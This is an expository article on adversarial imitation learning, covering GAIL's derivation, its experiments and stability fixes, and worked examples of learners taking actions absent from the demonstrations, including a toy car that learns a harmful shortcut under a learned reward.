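# Adversarial imitation learning: rewards from demonstrations and actions beyond them

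## Learning a task from demonstrations

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a program, the learner, to perform a task from recordings of an expert. The learner trains against a classifier, the discriminator, which learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The learner earns reward when the discriminator assigns its behaviour a high probability of being the expert's. Because the learner improves by trial and error, it can take actions that no recording contains. Some of these help, such as steering back onto the road after a skid that the recorded driver never had. Others do harm, or earn reward only because the discriminator misclassifies them.

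Adversarial methods belong to imitation learning, the wider study of learning from demonstrations. The field exists because people can often show a task more easily than they can program it. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide it into behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, and inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the objective behind them. Adversarial methods borrow from both, since they learn a reward but use it mainly to copy the expert.

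### States, actions and return

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), this consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of starting in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be the joint angles and speeds, the action might be the forces at the joints, and the reward might be the distance covered in that step.

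A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from the expert, also called the demonstrator. The return is the cumulative reward over an episode, which is one run of the task. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 after ten steps adds about 0.35. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. In imitation, the learner has no access to the task's real reward. Its "true return" is its return under that hidden reward, and the imitation gap is the expert's true return minus the learner's.

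One more quantity matters throughout. The occupancy measure ρ(s,a) counts how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a policy is always in state s at steps 0 and 2, and never at any other step. If it picks action a in that state half the time, then ρ(s,a) = 0.5 × (1 + 0.81) = 0.905.

The expected return is the sum of ρ(s,a) × r(s,a) over all pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every possible reward function, including the one the learner cannot see. That makes the measure a natural target for imitation. It also pins down the policy: as Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, recall from earlier work, dividing ρ(s,a) by the total for state s gives back π(a|s), and no other policy has the same measure. (In a state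 that the policy never visits the division is zero by zero, so behaviour there stays open.)

The learner has only a finite sample of the expert's visits. An unseen action is a state-action pair that occurs in no demonstration, and in a large environment nearly all pairs are unseen. The expert may avoid such a pair deliberately, or may not have needed it during the recording. Ho and Ermon point out that matching the recorded counts exactly would bar the learner from every unseen pair just because data is lacking. A workable method has to tolerate some mismatch, and its results depend heavily on which mismatches it tolerates.

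### Copying the actions, and how errors compound

Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and fits a policy to it by supervised learning. The learner does not act in the environment during training. This method can work well. Osa and colleagues describe ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon University project in which a neural network with one hidden layer of five units learned to map camera images to driving actions and drove a vehicle across North America.

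The weakness of cloning is that supervised learning assumes inputs at test time resemble those in training, but a policy's own actions determine which states it meets next. Demonstrations from a driver who always stays in the lane don't show how to return to it, so a cloned policy that drifts out has no example to copy.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded how much worse than the expert a cloned policy can do. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε on the states the expert visits, over a task of T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Its total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The chance of at least one mistake along the expert's path is at most Tε. After a mistake, the policy may be in states without data, where it can incur the full penalty on each of up to T remaining steps. Multiplying Tε by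 T gives the bound. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 out of a possible 100. For T = 1,000 and the same ε, it is 1,000, the maximum possible total.

The bound is a worst case, but it can be reached. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time receives its own previous prediction instead. With an error rate of 1% and a sequence of 100 items, the expected number of mistakes would be one if the program kept receiving the correct items. The formula for the example gives about 29 when it receives its own predictions.

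The same paper shows that the extra cost can grow more slowly with T. If the learner errs at rate ε on the states *it* visits, and a single wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, then the extra cost is at most uTε. Where the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Low error on the learner's own states requires information about those states. To collect it, the paper's algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), runs the learner and has the expert give the right action in each state the learner reached. It then retrains the learner on everything collected so far.

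Adversarial imitation also runs the learner in the environment, but does not ask the expert for more input. The discriminator scores whatever the learner does, using only the original demonstrations. Theorists still disagree about whether this added complexity is necessary or careful cloning would work as well.

### Inferring the reward, and why it is ambiguous

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same demonstrations and infers a reward function that would explain them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to more than 100,000 miles of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their program inferred how much the drivers favoured or avoided each kind of road and turn. On trips not used in training, its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a route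 planner that minimised travel time.

A reward can rank actions in states the expert never entered, whereas a list of copied actions covers only the recorded states. However, the demonstrations do not determine which reward is right. If every action earns zero, every policy is optimal, so a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), treated this degeneracy as a central problem of the field and suggested preferring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. More recordings do not remove the difficulty, because the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

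Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and neither do certain adjustments called reward shaping. But Gleave and Toyer observe that many other differences between candidate rewards do change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. Two rewards can both fit everything the expert did and still make opposite actions best in those states, which is where unseen actions occur.

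A similar choice arises among policies. One older approach asks the learner to match the expert's averages on chosen features of the task, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, matching them guarantees the same expected return. Many policies pass this test, however. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, select the most random of them, on the principle that a model should commit itself to nothing that the data do not require. Their measure of randomness, in its discounted form, is

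H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

The entropy is "causal" because each term depends only on what the learner knows when it acts. The entropy of whole trajectories would also include the environment's randomness, and Gleave and Toyer warn that maximising that entropy would push the learner towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

The policy that comes out has a simple form:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

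Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Here s′ is the next state, Q is an action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of s′, and V is a softened maximum of Q over the actions. An action's probability grows exponentially with its Q value, so given two actions with values 2 and 1, the policy takes them 73% and 27% of the time. A reward of zero everywhere now implies that the expert acts at random (as long as every state has the same number of actions), so it no longer fits a purposeful expert. Every action has a nonzero probability that depends on the inferred reward, even if no demonstration contains that action.

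A controller optimized for an inferred reward can outperform the demonstrations the reward came from. Ziebart and colleagues made five imperfect recordings of a simulated helicopter trying to hover, by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. They inferred a cost function from the recordings and computed the best controller for it. On the true cost, that controller did at least as well as the recorded flights, and often better. The guarantee that it would do at least as well depends on the true cost being quadratic, as the method assumed. This was true of the simulated task, but few tasks are known to match the assumed form.

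### From inferred rewards to a contest

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, because many of its algorithms must solve a full reinforcement-learning problem for every candidate reward they try. Ho and Ermon start from a version in which one side looks for a reward on which the expert does well and every other policy does badly, while the other side looks for a policy that does well on that reward. They noticed that this structure resembles a technique for generating images, which suggested a shortcut.

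That technique, the generative adversarial network, dates from 2014. A generator turns random numbers into artificial samples, such as pictures of faces. A discriminator receives a mixture of real and artificial samples and outputs D, the probability that a given sample is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to classify better and adjusting the generator to make the discriminator classify worse. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the best possible D for a sample x is p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the frequencies of x among real and generated samples. This equals 0.8 where real samples are four times as common, and 0.5 everywhere once the two distributions are the same. Adversarial imitation replaces the generator with a policy and the pictures with state-action pairs. D(s,a) is then the probability that the pair came from the expert, and the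 learned reward is computed from it. The discriminator also outputs a value for pairs it has not seen, whether or not the data provide any basis for it.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An unseen action can be uncertain in two ways. Model uncertainty is ignorance due to limited data, either about what the expert would do in a state or about what reward a state-action pair should get. Spread of return is how much the return varies between episodes of one fixed policy. More data reduces model uncertainty but not the spread of return. For example, a bet on a fair coin has a wide spread but no model uncertainty. A machine that always does the same thing has no spread, but if nobody has ever switched it on, there is a lot of model uncertainty about what it does.

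*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that represents its uncertainty about the demonstrator as a weighted set of hypotheses. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one hypothesis gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.4 and 0.6, the learner takes A with probability 0.4, takes B with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3. In a toy task about recommending restaurants to clients who like variety, it asked the demonstrator about 487 times per 32,768-step run, averaged over 20 runs. By the end it had little uncertainty left about the demonstrator, but its recommendations still varied from night to night, as the clients wished.

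A learner can match the expert's average return without matching the spread of its returns. Suppose a task has one state and two steps, and action A gives a reward of 1 while action B gives 0. An expert who plays A twice in half of all episodes and B twice in the rest gets a return of either 2 or 0. A learner that chooses between A and B by coin toss at each step has the same occupancy measure and the same average return of 1, but in half of its episodes its return is 1. Experiments mostly report the average return, which is the same for both.

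Four questions bring out how adversarial imitation methods differ:

- What reward did the method learn: an estimate of the expert's objective, or only a measure of resemblance to the expert?
- Where did the unseen actions come from? Candidates include the randomness of the policy, a discriminator that generalises from nearby data, and a second objective alongside imitation.
- How uncertain were the consequences of those actions, in ignorance and in spread?
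- What happened to the true return? The imitation gap may shrink or widen, and it turns negative when the learner outscores its demonstrator.

The learned reward can rise while the true return falls, so experimenters can measure true return only on a task whose real reward they know but hide from the learner.

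## Generative adversarial imitation learning on simulated control tasks

Ho and Ermon presented generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) at NeurIPS in 2016. They argued that someone who only wants a policy has little use for the reward that inverse reinforcement learning infers first. So they worked out which policy results from inferring a reward and then training on it, and looked for a way to learn that policy directly.

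### What the two stages compute

The paper uses costs instead of rewards. The cost c(s,a) is a reward with its sign changed, so the learner wants a low total. The inference stage looks for the cost function c that makes this expression as large as possible:

−ψ(c) + min over π of [ −H(π) + E_π[c] ] − E_E[c]

E_π[c] is the expected discounted total cost of policy π, E_E[c] is the expert's, and H(π) is the causal entropy, which measures how random the policy is. The bracket is the lowest total that any policy can reach under c, with some credit for randomness. A cost function therefore scores well if it assigns a low total to the expert and a high one to every other policy. The regulariser ψ assigns a penalty to each cost function, and the designer chooses it to discourage far-fetched ones. Without it, a search over all possible cost functions would overfit a small set of recordings.

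The second stage takes the winning cost function, c̃, and finds the policy that minimises −H(π) + E_π[c̃]. Ho and Ermon proved that this policy is also the one that minimises

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert. No cost function appears in this problem any more. The learner has to stay random while keeping its visits close to the expert's, and ψ* determines what counts as close.

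The star stands for the convex conjugate. For a function f, the conjugate is

f*(x) = max over y of [ x·y − f(y) ]

The convex conjugate ψ*(x) is the maximum of x·y − ψ(y) over all y (strictly a supremum, because the maximum may not exist). Here y is a cost function c, and x is the difference between the learner's and expert's occupancy measures, ρ_π − ρ_E. The product x·y is the sum of (ρ_π − ρ_E) × c over all state-action pairs, which is the learner's expected cost minus the expert's. So ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) is the learner's largest excess cost under any cost function, after subtracting that function's penalty. Suppose the penalty for one pair is c²/2 and the learner's discounted visits to it exceed the expert's by 0.3. The maximum of 0.3c − c²/2 is 0.045, at c = 0.3. Doubling the difference to 0.6 raises the maximum to 0.18, four times as much, so this choice of ψ amounts to measuring closeness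 by squared distance.

### Why the result holds

The proof rewrites everything in terms of occupancy measures, because expected cost is a simple weighted sum of ρ, whereas its dependence on π is complicated. Any weighted average of two valid occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy, so the valid measures form a convex set. Now define

L(ρ,c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ (ρ − ρ_E) × c

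where H(ρ) is the entropy of the policy that ρ belongs to. The inference stage first minimises L over ρ and then maximises the result over c. The problem in the theorem has the opposite order: maximising over c turns the last two terms into ψ*(ρ − ρ_E), and the minimisation over ρ comes afterwards.

In general, the order in which ρ and c are chosen can change the value of L, because the second choice can depend on the first. Here L is convex in ρ and concave in c, so a classical minimax theorem guarantees the same value in either order. The two solutions then form a saddle point, where changing ρ alone cannot lower L and changing c alone cannot raise it. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the cost half of this saddle point, and reinforcement learning on that cost then minimises L over ρ. Because L is *strictly* convex in ρ, it has only one minimum, so the resulting policy must be the other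 half of the saddle point.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, but the experiments used continuous ones, with neural networks that make the optimization problem non-convex in their weights. The theorem explains the algorithm's objective but does not guarantee that training achieves it.

### Exact matching and the ban on unseen pairs

If ψ is zero for every cost function, the conjugate is the largest value of Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) × c, where c can be arbitrarily large. If the learner's visits to some state-action pair exceed the expert's by 0.001, a cost of a million on that pair adds 1,000 to the sum, and a larger cost adds more. The conjugate is therefore infinite unless the two measures agree on every pair, so the learner has to match the expert exactly.

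This would imitate the expert perfectly if the expert's true occupancy measure were known. When the measure is estimated by counting over a finite set of recordings, however, it rules out every state-action pair missing from them, because the penalty for such a pair is unlimited.

Older methods avoided the problem by allowing only costs that are weighted sums of hand-chosen features. In the theorem's terms, their ψ is zero for the allowed costs and infinite for all others. This restriction works in large environments, but it fails if no allowed cost explains the expert's behaviour, which is common unless someone designs the features carefully.

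### From regulariser to classifier

Ho and Ermon chose a ψ that admits any negative cost function and adjusts to the data:

ψ(c) = E_E[ g(c(s,a)) ], with g(x) = −x − log(1 − eˣ) for x < 0

and an infinite penalty if c is zero or positive anywhere. The penalty g is smallest, about 1.39, at a cost of −0.69. It rises to 2.45 at a cost of −0.1 and keeps climbing without limit as the cost approaches zero. A cost function thus pays heavily for treating the expert's own behaviour as expensive.

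The formula looks arbitrary until one writes the cost as c = log(1 − D), where D is a number between 0 and 1. Then g(c) equals −log(1 − D) − log D. Putting this into the definition of the conjugate cancels one of the expert's terms and leaves

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D of { E_E[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] }

This is the standard objective for training a classifier that estimates the probability D that each pair came from the expert. Searching for a worst-case cost therefore means training this classifier, the discriminator.

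The best discriminator follows from a line of calculus. For a single pair the objective is ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D). Its derivative, ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D), is zero at

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

the same ratio as in image generation. Substituting it back gives, up to the constant 2 log 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. To compute it, scale each measure so that it sums to 1 and let m be the average of the two. The divergence is KL(ρ_π‖m) + KL(ρ_E‖m), where KL(p‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of p log(p/q). (Many texts, including Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, give each term a weight of one half, which only halves the result.) The divergence is 0 when the measures are equal and 2 log 2, or about 1.39, when they have no pair in common. For an expert who divides its visits 80–20 between two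 pairs and a learner who divides them 20–80, it is about 0.39.

The penalty for unseen pairs is now limited. If 1% of the learner's visits go to pairs that the expert never visits, those pairs add 0.01 × log 2, or about 0.007, to the divergence. Visiting some of them can still lower the total divergence if it helps the learner match the expert elsewhere.

In continuous environments, a learner almost never repeats a recorded state-action pair exactly. A discriminator that memorised the recordings could therefore assign D = 0 to all of the learner's pairs, and the divergence would stay at its maximum however the learner changed its behaviour. To avoid this, GAIL needs a discriminator that gives similar scores to similar pairs, which neural networks tend to do.

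### A reward that ends up flat

When the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, D is 1/2 for every state-action pair they visit. The reward, −log(1 − D), is then 0.69 for all these pairs, so the discriminator no longer ranks any of these actions above another. For pairs that neither visits, the formula for D gives 0/0, so the theory does not determine the score.

During training, the discriminator's output compares how often the expert and the learner visit a state-action pair, so it doesn't estimate the expert's objective either. Kang points out that log(D/(1 − D)) equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π). If a rare manoeuvre makes up 1% of the expert's visits and 0.1% of the learner's, its D is 0.91. An action that makes up 30% of both has a D of 0.5, even if the whole task depends on it. If the learner overshoots and the manoeuvre grows to 4% of its visits, D drops to 0.2. The reward indicates what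 the learner should do more or less of at that moment, and it changes as the learner changes.

A discriminator output near 1/2 can mean either that imitation has succeeded or that the discriminator is weak. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained GAIL on a simulated version of Klask, a table game in which two players steer magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. The learner played badly, drifting passively towards the centre, although the discriminator's average loss looked healthy at about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a classifier that always outputs 1/2. The researchers then varied the distance between peg and ball while holding everything else fixed. The discriminator consistently scored shorter distances as more expert-like, but its output moved only between 0.50 and 0.52, which gave the learner very little signal to learn from. They caution that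 this narrow range may not be the cause of the bad play, because their learner could move its peg five times as fast as the expert and the discriminator may have relied on speed instead.

### The algorithm

GAIL starts with a policy network and a discriminator network. It then repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights a little, so that D rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the learner's.
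3. Adjust the policy's weights a little, so that actions followed by a high total of −log(1 − D) become more likely.

The third step is ordinary reinforcement learning with the discriminator's output as the reward. For each action, the program estimates Q(s,a), the discounted total reward that follows it. An action that differs from the expert's can still have a high Q if it leads to states where the learner can behave like the expert. Behaviour cloning ignores these later effects because it scores each action separately. An optional term with weight λ also rewards the policy for entropy.

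Estimates of Q from a limited number of runs are noisy, and a large step based on a bad estimate could wreck the policy. Ho and Ermon therefore used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy's action probabilities, measured by the average KL divergence over the visited states. Newer implementations often use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler method with the same purpose. The GAIL baseline in *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for whole-body robot control, uses PPO.

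GAIL saves computation over inverse reinforcement learning because it takes only one small policy step for each change in the cost.

The original paper uses the opposite labels. There, D is the probability that a pair came from the *learner*, and the policy minimises the cost log D. Replacing D by 1 − D gives the formulas above. This reversal can easily cause sign errors in code. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) mention it in a footnote in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*

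### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested the algorithm on nine simulated tasks. Three were classic small problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo. In Reacher, a two-joint arm moves its tip to a target. In the other five, a body has to move forward. The bodies range from the one-legged Hopper to the Humanoid, which has a state of 376 numbers and 17 joint controls.

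The experts were policies trained with TRPO on each task's true cost, which the learner did not see. Each recorded trajectory contained about 50 state-action pairs. The learner received between 1 and 25 trajectories, or between 80 and 240 for the Humanoid, so the smallest Humanoid dataset had only about 4,000 pairs.

GAIL was compared with three baselines. Behaviour cloning was trained on 70% of the state-action pairs, and the rest were used to determine when to stop training. Feature expectation matching and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning, two of the older methods with restricted cost functions, had the same amount of interaction with the environment as GAIL.

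The table shows average true returns with the smallest dataset for each MuJoCo task. Higher is better, and GAIL ran without the entropy term.

| Task | Trajectories | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
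| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, GAIL reached at least 0.7 on the five locomotion tasks with every dataset size. Cloning improved with more data but never got above 0.6 on the Humanoid, even with 240 trajectories. The older methods were erratic. With four trajectories, feature expectation matching equalled the expert on Hopper, and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning slightly outscored GAIL on Walker. On Ant, both did far worse than the random policy.

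Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always did better than the baselines on the three small problems, but in their own figures several methods reached the maximum of 200 on the pole task, and feature expectation matching scored higher than GAIL in four of the other eight settings, by about two points or less. Those differences are well within the variation between episodes.

GAIL sometimes scored higher than the expert it imitated. With 240 trajectories, the Humanoid learner averaged 10,362, an imitation gap of about −790. Its returns also varied less, with a standard deviation of 61 compared with the expert's 1,751, possibly because the expert fell over in some episodes and the learner did not. GAIL's objective does not reward exceeding the expert's return, so this gain is incidental. On Walker with four trajectories, the learner's returns varied more than the expert's, with a standard deviation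 of 2,848 around an average of 4,878.

On Reacher, by contrast, cloning outperformed GAIL. Cloning came close to the expert with very little data, while GAIL with four trajectories did worse than acting at random. Adding the entropy term with λ = 0.001 raised GAIL's average from −67.2 to −32.4, still far behind cloning's −11.0. With 18 trajectories the two were nearly equal, at −4.8 for cloning and −5.0 for GAIL with λ = 0.01. A plausible reason for cloning's advantage is that Reacher episodes are short, which leaves little time for the compounding errors that GAIL was meant to prevent.

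Two features of the experiments limit what one can conclude from them. Ho and Ermon repeated the training from seven starting points on the small problems and Reacher, but report no repeats for the five locomotion tasks. Cloning's results on Walker suggest how misleading a single run can be, since its average return was 5,947 with 11 trajectories but 1,264 with 18. The demonstrations also came from trained policies rather than people. Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices, found that such demonstrations are a poor stand-in for human ones. Both the performance of adversarial methods and the relative merits of the design choices differed between the two kinds of data.

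### The price in practice runs

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. On the Humanoid, training ran for 1,500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 75 million in all. The other locomotion tasks took 25 million each, Reacher took 10 million and the small problems took 1.5 million. According to Ho and Ermon, this is about as much as TRPO needed to train the experts with access to the true cost function. A simulator can easily supply that much experience, but a physical robot would wear out and could do damage in the early rounds.

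The method needs many interactions with the environment because of how it finds its actions. Ho and Ermon say it explores randomly to find which actions bring its occupancy measure closer to the expert's, whereas a method like DAgger can ask the expert. In most of their experiments the entropy weight λ was zero, so nothing encouraged exploration beyond the randomness already in the policy. The algorithm also does not distinguish a high score based on plenty of data from one that is a guess.

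Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning considerably, but later tests mostly did not support this. *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* (Jena, Liu and Sycara, 2020) compared GAIL from a random start with GAIL from a cloned policy on five tasks. The cloned start made no difference on Reacher and was worse on the other four tasks. On Hopper, the average return was 14, compared with 3,036 from a random start. Orsini and colleagues, using more recent algorithms, found a very small gain in most environments. They also found that the cloned policy usually got worse soon after adversarial training began. They attribute this to the discriminator and the value network, which still have random weights at that point and push the policy in arbitrary directions.

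Jena and colleagues had more success shifting gradually from cloning to GAIL. They trained the policy on a mixture of the two objectives and halved the weight of the cloning part every ten rounds. The policy learned faster than with plain GAIL, and on Ant it reached a final return of 3,942, compared with 2,733. Orsini and colleagues found that using an off-policy algorithm, which keeps learning from old experience instead of discarding it after each update, was more important for reducing the amount of practice needed.

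### Keeping the training stable

In adversarial training, the discriminator adapts each time the policy improves, which changes the reward the policy is trained to maximize. The true return can therefore keep rising and falling for as long as training continues.

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, analysed this with control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. They treated training as a continuous motion and asked whether the desired point, where the policy equals the expert's and D is 1/2, is a resting point, meaning that training would stay there once it arrived. It is not if the entropy term is active. The discriminator's reward at that point is the same for every action, so only the entropy term's bonus for randomness acts on the policy, and it pushes the policy away from the expert's. Setting λ to zero makes the desired point a resting point,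 but Luo and colleagues want to keep the entropy term because it helps exploration and prevents overfitting. Ho and Ermon mostly used λ = 0, so this argument can't account for instability in their setting, although training may still circle around a resting point without settling there.

The proposed remedy has one part for the discriminator and one for the policy. Luo and colleagues proved that with both parts, training settles at the desired point if it starts close enough, but their proof covers only a simplified setting where episodes last a single step. The policy's part requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner doesn't have, so the practical version keeps only the discriminator's part, a penalty of (k/2)(D − 1/2)² that discourages confident outputs. This version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting.

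The controlled version still works well in experiments. On Ant, its return averaged 2,411 with a standard deviation of 21, compared with 2,087 and 187 for ordinary GAIL. The expert averaged 2,408. Luo and colleagues also added the penalty to a later variant of GAIL that reuses old experience. The variant then converged five times as fast on Hopper, and the oscillations in its return on Ant shrank by a factor of about ten. In the same comparison, behaviour cloning equalled or beat ordinary GAIL on every one of the five tasks except Ant, an awkward result for adversarial methods in general. The large advantage that GAIL showed in 2016 evidently depends on the amount of data and on how well the researchers set up the cloning.

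Other remedies change the reward itself. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that −log(1 − D) grows without limit as D approaches 1, so a single overconfident output can destabilize the policy. It lists capping the reward as a fix; limiting D to 0.99, for example, keeps the reward below about 4.6. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose new reward formulas. The best one, which stays between 0 and 1, made training more stable than GAIL's reward did. Orsini and colleagues tested ways of regularizing the discriminator and found that they matter mainly on tasks at least as hard as the Humanoid, where generic techniques such as weight decay often do as well as ones designed for adversarial training.

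No single replacement for GAIL is steadier on every task. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) measures fluctuation as the average distance between each episode's return and a smoothed curve of the returns. A newer method called RAIL fluctuated less than GAIL on three tasks (3.5 against 6.4 on Hopper, for example) but more on Ant (14.8 against 10.1).

Training can also become unstable when the discriminator becomes too accurate too early. If it distinguishes every learner pair from every expert pair with near certainty, D is close to 0 wherever the learner goes, so the reward is almost flat and gives the learner almost no guidance on which changes would help. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common cause in legged robots. The demonstrations are human movements that software has converted to a robot's proportions, and the conversion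 can leave feet sliding or sinking into the floor. No policy can reproduce these defects under the simulator's physics, so the discriminator can separate learner pairs from expert pairs by the defects alone.

They replace the expert data with a second policy, which trains at the same time to follow the converted movements as closely as the simulated physics allows. The discriminator compares the learner with this policy instead of with the recordings. Both policies act with some randomness, which makes them harder to tell apart. In simulation, the discriminator's outputs for the two policies converged without early saturation. Zhang and colleagues warn that the randomness needs a limit, because too much of it makes the reward less informative.

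## How a learner comes to take actions no demonstration shows

GAIL trains policies to imitate recorded demonstrations, but they can also handle situations that no demonstration contains. The invented example below shows how a learner can learn a useful action that nobody demonstrated, and how the same process can lead it to an action the expert would refuse to take.

### A car, a road and a verge

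The car is either on the road (R) or on the verge (V). On the road, its only action is to keep straight, which keeps it on the road with probability 0.9 and lets it slide onto the verge with probability 0.1. On the verge, it can keep straight, which leaves it there, or steer back, which returns it to the road with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it on the verge. In the single demonstration, the car happens never to slide, so the only state-action pair shown is keeping straight on the road.

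In GAIL the reward changes during training. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold it fixed at 1 for the demonstrated pair and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of 0.9. If v(R) and v(V) are the expected returns from the two states, then

v(R) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 v(R) + 0.1 v(V)]

and the rest depends on what the car does on the verge. If it keeps straight there, it never earns anything again, so v(V) = 0 and v(R) = 1/0.19 = 5.26. If it steers back,

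v(V) = 0.9 × [0.8 v(R) + 0.2 v(V)]

which gives v(V) = 0.878 v(R) and v(R) = 9.01. A cloned policy has no data for the verge. If it picks between the two actions at random, v(R) is 8.36. (A real cloned network could do worse, since keeping straight is the only thing it has learned to do.)

Neither action on the verge earns immediate reward, so the learner can only learn to recover from later reward. If it still chooses at random on the verge, steering back has a Q value of 7.20 and keeping straight has one of 5.89, because steering back usually leads to a state where the car can earn reward again. Reinforcement learning therefore makes steering back more likely. With a discount factor of zero, both actions would have a Q value of zero, and the learner would not learn to prefer steering back.

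Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) tested almost the same reward in experiments in *SQIL*. Their method has no discriminator. Every demonstrated step gets a reward of 1, and every step the learner takes gets 0, even if it copies the expert perfectly. Each training batch contains equal numbers of demonstrated and learner steps, which keeps the average reward for expert-like behaviour at one half or more.

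In one test, the learner drove a simulated racing car using camera images. All the demonstrations began with the car pointing along the track, but the learner's car started at a right angle to it. The cloned policy tended to drive straight ahead into the grass and scored −45. The SQIL policy turned sharply through the grass, got back onto the road and then drove like the expert. It scored 375, compared with the expert's 480. When the car started in the usual direction, both methods scored about 700.

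A second test, on the game Lunar Lander, measured how much of the recovery depended on later reward. From a starting position that no demonstration visits, SQIL landed successfully 89% of the time and cloning 7%. Setting the discount factor to zero cut SQIL's success rate to 41%. The rate fell from 89% to 47% when a random policy collected the practice data instead of the learner, and to 12% without any practice data. SQIL's success therefore depended on both later reward and practice in the states its own policy reaches.

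GAIL reached 67% on Lunar Lander, but on the racing task it scored −97, worse than a random policy. It also failed when it started in the usual direction. Reddy and colleagues think the discriminator had difficulty learning a useful reward from images. A learner can use later reward to learn a recovery only if the reward on the demonstrated path is informative.

### The shortcut across the pavement

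Suppose the car has a third action on the verge, cutting across a pavement, which always returns it to the road in one step. Then v(V) = 0.9 v(R), and v(R) rises from 9.01 with steering back to 9.17 with the pavement, so the learner prefers the pavement.

The expert might never do this, because people walk there. But a recording without a slide contains no evidence about what the expert would do after one. None of the three verge actions appears in the recording, and the learned reward treats them alike.

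Suppose the true reward equals the learned one except that it subtracts 10 for each crossing of the pavement. The true return from the road is then 0.92 for the learner that cuts across and 9.01 for one that steers back. Cutting across raises the learned return by 0.16 but lowers the true return by about 8. Any penalty above 0.2 per crossing makes the shortcut the worse choice.

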